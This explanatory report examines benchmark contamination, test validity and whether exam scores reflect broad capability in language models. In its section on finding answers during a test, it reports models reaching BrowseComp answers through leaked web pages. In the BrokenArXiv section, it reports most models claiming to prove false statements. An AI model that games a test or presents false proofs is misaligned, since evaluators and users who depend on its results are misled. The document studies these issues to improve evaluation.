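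DROP may have a similar problem. All four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of its questions. Many DROP questions share a passage, so the prompt may already contain the passage needed for a match, and a model could then guess a common question about it.

The method can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same questions as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of them. But only 6.1% counted as leaked under the strict rule, because the official solutions in the two versions can differ. The zeros for MATH-500 therefore do not prove that the models never trained on it. The method also requires raw access to a model that continues the text it is given, which companies seldom offer for commercial models.

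#### What the adjusted score measures

The adjusted score counts every question found leaked as wrong and leaves the total number of questions unchanged. With *L* as the share found leaked,

adjusted score = (1 − *L*) × accuracy on the rest

This adjustment gives a model no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. Suppose 80% of a test has leaked to a model that could solve 90% of it unaided. Its adjusted score would be 20% × 90% = 18%. So ERNIE could be very good at school arithmetic despite its adjusted GSM8K score of 17.2%.

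The same figures give ERNIE's accuracy on the leaked questions and on the rest. Its reported score on GPQA-Main is 59.15% and its adjusted score is 32.81%, so it answered (59.15 − 32.81)/0.346 = 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 32.81/0.654 = 50% of the rest.

| Test | Reported score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
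| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the questions not identified as leaked as on the leaked ones, so there is little sign that the leak helped. On GPQA-Main the difference is large, and ERNIE's score without the leaked questions is about the same as the 50.9% that DeepSeek and MiMo each scored on the full set. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule, which counts a question as leaked only if the model also wrote the right answer, and so favours questions it can solve. If a match requires only the question and options, ERNIE's accuracy is 71% on the leaked questions and 52% on the rest.

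*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* emphasises that the adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This happens because the adjustment gives no credit for leaked questions. If each test were scored only on the questions not found to be leaked, ERNIE would average about 84, still the highest of the four models.

But 84 is probably too high. Some of the remaining questions may have leaked without being detected, which would inflate both this figure and the adjusted score. Training on the leaked questions may also have improved ERNIE's answers to the others, as it did for the murder mysteries in Spiesberger's experiment. ERNIE's average without any leak is probably between 68.6 and 84, though neither figure is a strict limit.

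### A leak found by reading the data

In July 2026, outsiders discovered reworded GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S, an open German and English model. Its developers confirmed the leak in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). They had meant to include reworded questions from 25 standard tests, using only those that each test's makers had set aside for training. GPQA has no separate training questions, but its single file has the default label "train". The developers' program selected files by label, so reworded GPQA questions entered the data in English and machine-translated German.

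The developers had watched the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later stage of training, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the data. Scores on other tests rose by similar amounts, including 18.3 points on HumanEval. Nobody has retrained the model without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much of the 11-point rise those questions caused.

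Methods that look for exact recall would probably have missed this leak, because the model had trained on different wording. People found it because the developers had published the data. The developers then removed their GPQA results, deleted the questions from the published dataset, and found the same mistake with three other tests that they had not used for scoring. They now use a hand-made list to check which part of each test is meant for training, and they search the final data for runs of words shared with the tests, though that search could also miss reworded questions.

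### Coding tests

Coding tests built from public software have a further weakness, because the software itself contains the solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This shows that some tasks leaked, but not how many. OpenAI also dropped the test because it found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed.

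OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can find leaked answers while taking a test, even if its training data contain none. It may search for the wording of a question and open a page that lists the answer. In March 2026, Anthropic described this problem on BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure facts online.

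Testers can handle such leaks by blocking the leaked pages and rerunning the affected questions, as Anthropic did. In one set of results for Claude Opus 4.6, it found 11 answers the model had reached in unintended ways. The model still got eight of those questions right on the rerun, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got five right on the rerun. Counting all 22 answers as wrong would have removed credit for 13 questions that the models could answer without the leaked pages. A tester can't run the same check for a leak in the training data without retraining the model.

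A new test year gives no protection against leaks through web search once people have posted solutions, even if the model's training ended months before the exam. If the exam is meant to measure what a model can work out by itself, testers can switch off web access. If the test requires searching, they have to block pages with known answers and check which pages the model opened, since other sites may have copies.

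## Whether exam scores predict results on other tests and in use

A model can score well on an exam without having seen leaked questions or been tuned for the exam, and still be good at only one kind of question. Researchers check for this by comparing the exam score with the model's results on other tests and in real tasks.

### Tests that rank models alike

Models ranking similarly on different tests is some evidence of a broad ability. Balunovic and colleagues, who compared two years of AIME, also compared model rankings across 2025 competitions. The rank correlation was above 0.8 between every pair of AIME, HMMT and CMIMC (a competition organised at Carnegie Mellon University). The researchers concluded that results on one competition carry over to similar ones.

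The agreement extends beyond mathematics. Epoch AI compared model rankings from about 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Its summary gives medians of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, though the page swaps these two figures in one place. A model that does well in mathematics therefore usually does well in coding too. Because the two medians are close, these scores give only weak evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

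*Factor analysis* looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied it to 156 models and ten tests, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores on a set of mental tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

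*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 entries on a public ranking of open models. A structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each test predicted held-out answers with the smallest average error. Each test-specific factor could reflect real skill in the subject or practice for that particular test.

A large general factor is mostly another way of stating that the tests correlate. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation accounts for this share of it:

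share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.73, the first factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10 = 76% of the variance, almost exactly what Haznitrama and colleagues found. Factor analysis summarises how closely the tests agree, but it does not explain why they agree.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Models rarely take all the same tests, which makes them hard to compare. *Item response theory* offers a way round this. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains, it estimates the ability of those taking a test and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In its simplest version, known as the Rasch model,

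P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%, and two units above, it is 88%. Two models that took different exams can then share a scale, as long as other models took both.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole tests. In the method behind it, described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the predicted score of model *m* on test *t* is

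score = 1/(1 + e^−*a*ₜ(*C*ₘ − *D*ₜ))

*C*ₘ is the model's capability and *D*ₜ is the test's difficulty. The slope *a*ₜ is steep if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The researchers put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For an invented test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of all possible model-test pairs. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four test results before it places a model on the scale.

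Unlike true item response theory, the method uses each test's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. As a result, splitting one test into two similar halves would make it count twice.

A single capability estimate for each model, which combines its exam scores, accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results on tests with more than 40 scores. The estimate also predicted a measure outside ordinary exams, the "time horizon" from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single tests. This is the best evidence here that exam scores reflect a broad capability, because the combined score predicted a different kind of result better than most individual exams did.

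### Other reasons why scores rise together

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone produces high correlations between test scores. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills through separate work, and three generations of models average 40%, 60% and 80% on a test of each skill. Within a generation, scores on the two tests vary independently of each other, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the tests is then zero among models of the same generation. Across all the models, the variance between generations is 267 and the variance within them is 25, so the correlation is 267/(267 + 25) = 0.91.

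Epoch AI acknowledges that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. The same problem affects the comparison with time horizons, which have also risen from year to year, and may affect the mathematics competitions. Balunovic and colleagues list scores for the twelve leading models of the time, and among these the three correlations are only 0.59, 0.63 and 0.71. GLM 4.5 came second on AIME and ninth on CMIMC. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, since each competition has just 30 or 40 problems.

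Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to a still substantial 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters in each model. The thesis argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. But larger models may really be more able across many tasks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the ability researchers want to measure.

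Krakauer adds that models are less independent of one another than people taking a test, because they learn from overlapping web text and their developers tune them to the same well-known tests. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on public rankings are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would.

The index can't remove the effects of tuning either. If a developer tunes a model to one test, its score there will be higher than predicted. If the developer tunes it to most of the famous tests, the model's capability estimate rises and no single score stands out. If every model gains equally from a leak, the formula treats the leaked test as easier. Epoch AI warns that tuning can make the index overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open models tune more aggressively.

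Unequal tuning can also hide agreement between tests. When researchers gave every model the same practice before each test, the rankings became more alike, so practice alone does not explain the high correlations between tests.

#### One ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

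The essay finds some evidence for the second. A general component captured about half the variation in scores. A much smaller component, which was only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at carrying out computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on this smaller component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding.

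Krakauer found that the general factor had weakened. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, so the largest component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

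An unusual test that developers have not prepared for is a better way to tell whether high scores reflect broad ability or preparation for the tests. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this by adapting three psychological tests, including one that requires the model to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on eleven standard tests. That favours broad ability, but the comparison covers only ten models, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. One part of the set, picture puzzles, had almost no correlation with the standard tests (0.09).

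### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation describes how models compare with one another but does not show how well any of them performs. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test called BrokenArXiv, which uses statements from recent mathematics papers, altered to be false. The tester asks the model to prove each one. The model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it has no proof.

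| Model | Contests with a final answer | USAMO 2026 (proofs) | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.75, about as high as Epoch AI's median. Yet six of the seven models claimed to prove most of the false statements. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on the contest but passed just 4.5% of the time, a gap that the correlation would not lead someone to expect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs.

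Some of these failures may come from a tendency to do what the user asks rather than from weak mathematical ability. Either way, the false proof is a problem for a mathematician who relies on the model. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are already out of date.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A solution to an open problem is a different kind of evidence, because there was no answer to leak. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how many arithmetic operations it takes to multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 over several decades. Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the new proof establishes the lowest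 possible exponent as exactly 9/4. According to Maier, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper adds a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, and the exponent is formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the AI system could not have reached 9/4 by repeating the common guess. Memorized answers and practice on past exam papers can't explain this result.

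The system could still have learned many of the necessary ideas from published work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) and Yam News. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work on which it rests. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so relying on it doesn't make the proof less of an achievement.

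These proofs show what particular systems can do with whatever computing power and human direction OpenAI gave them. They are weak evidence about a cheaper model from the same company, or a rival's model with the same AIME score. They also don't establish a success rate, because a developer could announce the same two solutions after trying three problems or three hundred. An exam score does count failures, although solving exam questions is much less impressive than solving an open problem.

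### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability a test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well makers of language-model tests had addressed construct validity. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from recent years up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced a test.

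About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence that the test was valid, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

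The percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to make judgments. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies published outside conferences, including some influential ones.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how a claim can go beyond what a test supports. They consider it a generally valid measure of school arithmetic problems. Its makers also present it as a way to study reasoning, but the evidence for that is less clear because the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation. AIME has a similar limitation. Its writers choose numbers that people can handle without a calculator, so a high score does not show that a model can work reliably with larger numbers.

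### The bar exam and the choice of comparison group

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed this score at around the 90th percentile of candidates. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, published in 2024, Eric Martínez recalculated the percentile by comparing the same score with those of a different group of people.

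| People GPT-4 is compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in February | near the 90th | not given |
| Candidates in July | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

Many people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and these repeat takers score lower on average. Comparing GPT-4 with everyone who takes the exam in February is legitimate, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 compares with people who qualify as lawyers. Compared with those people, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor on the essays.

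Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were marked, so even the essay percentiles are uncertain. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and these figures don't describe current models. The same ambiguity affects any claim that a model beats "the average person" or "most experts" on an exam.

### Medical advice with a person in between

Andrew Bean, who led the review of tests, also led *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), a randomized study of what happens when members of the public use a model. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

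The researchers assigned each person at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

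People who used a model did no better than the control group at naming a condition or choosing the right action. At naming a condition, the models alone scored more than 60 points higher than the people using them. The models alone were much less reliable at choosing the right action, so their errors explain part of the users' poor results on that task.

An exam question supplies the relevant facts in one paragraph, but a person asking a model for medical advice has to decide which symptoms to mention and then recognise the right suggestion in the reply. The researchers found that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do when they used the model.

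All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions or give clearer answers, and the study can't show how much that would help. The participants read about invented cases, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully.

By contrast, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) found benefits from using a language model, although its users were clinicians. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on GPT-4o, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, helped to run the study.

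Both studies used GPT-4o, and its medical exam scores were the same in each. In Nairobi, trained staff had already examined the patient and recorded the findings, and the tool gave warnings without anyone having to ask the right question.
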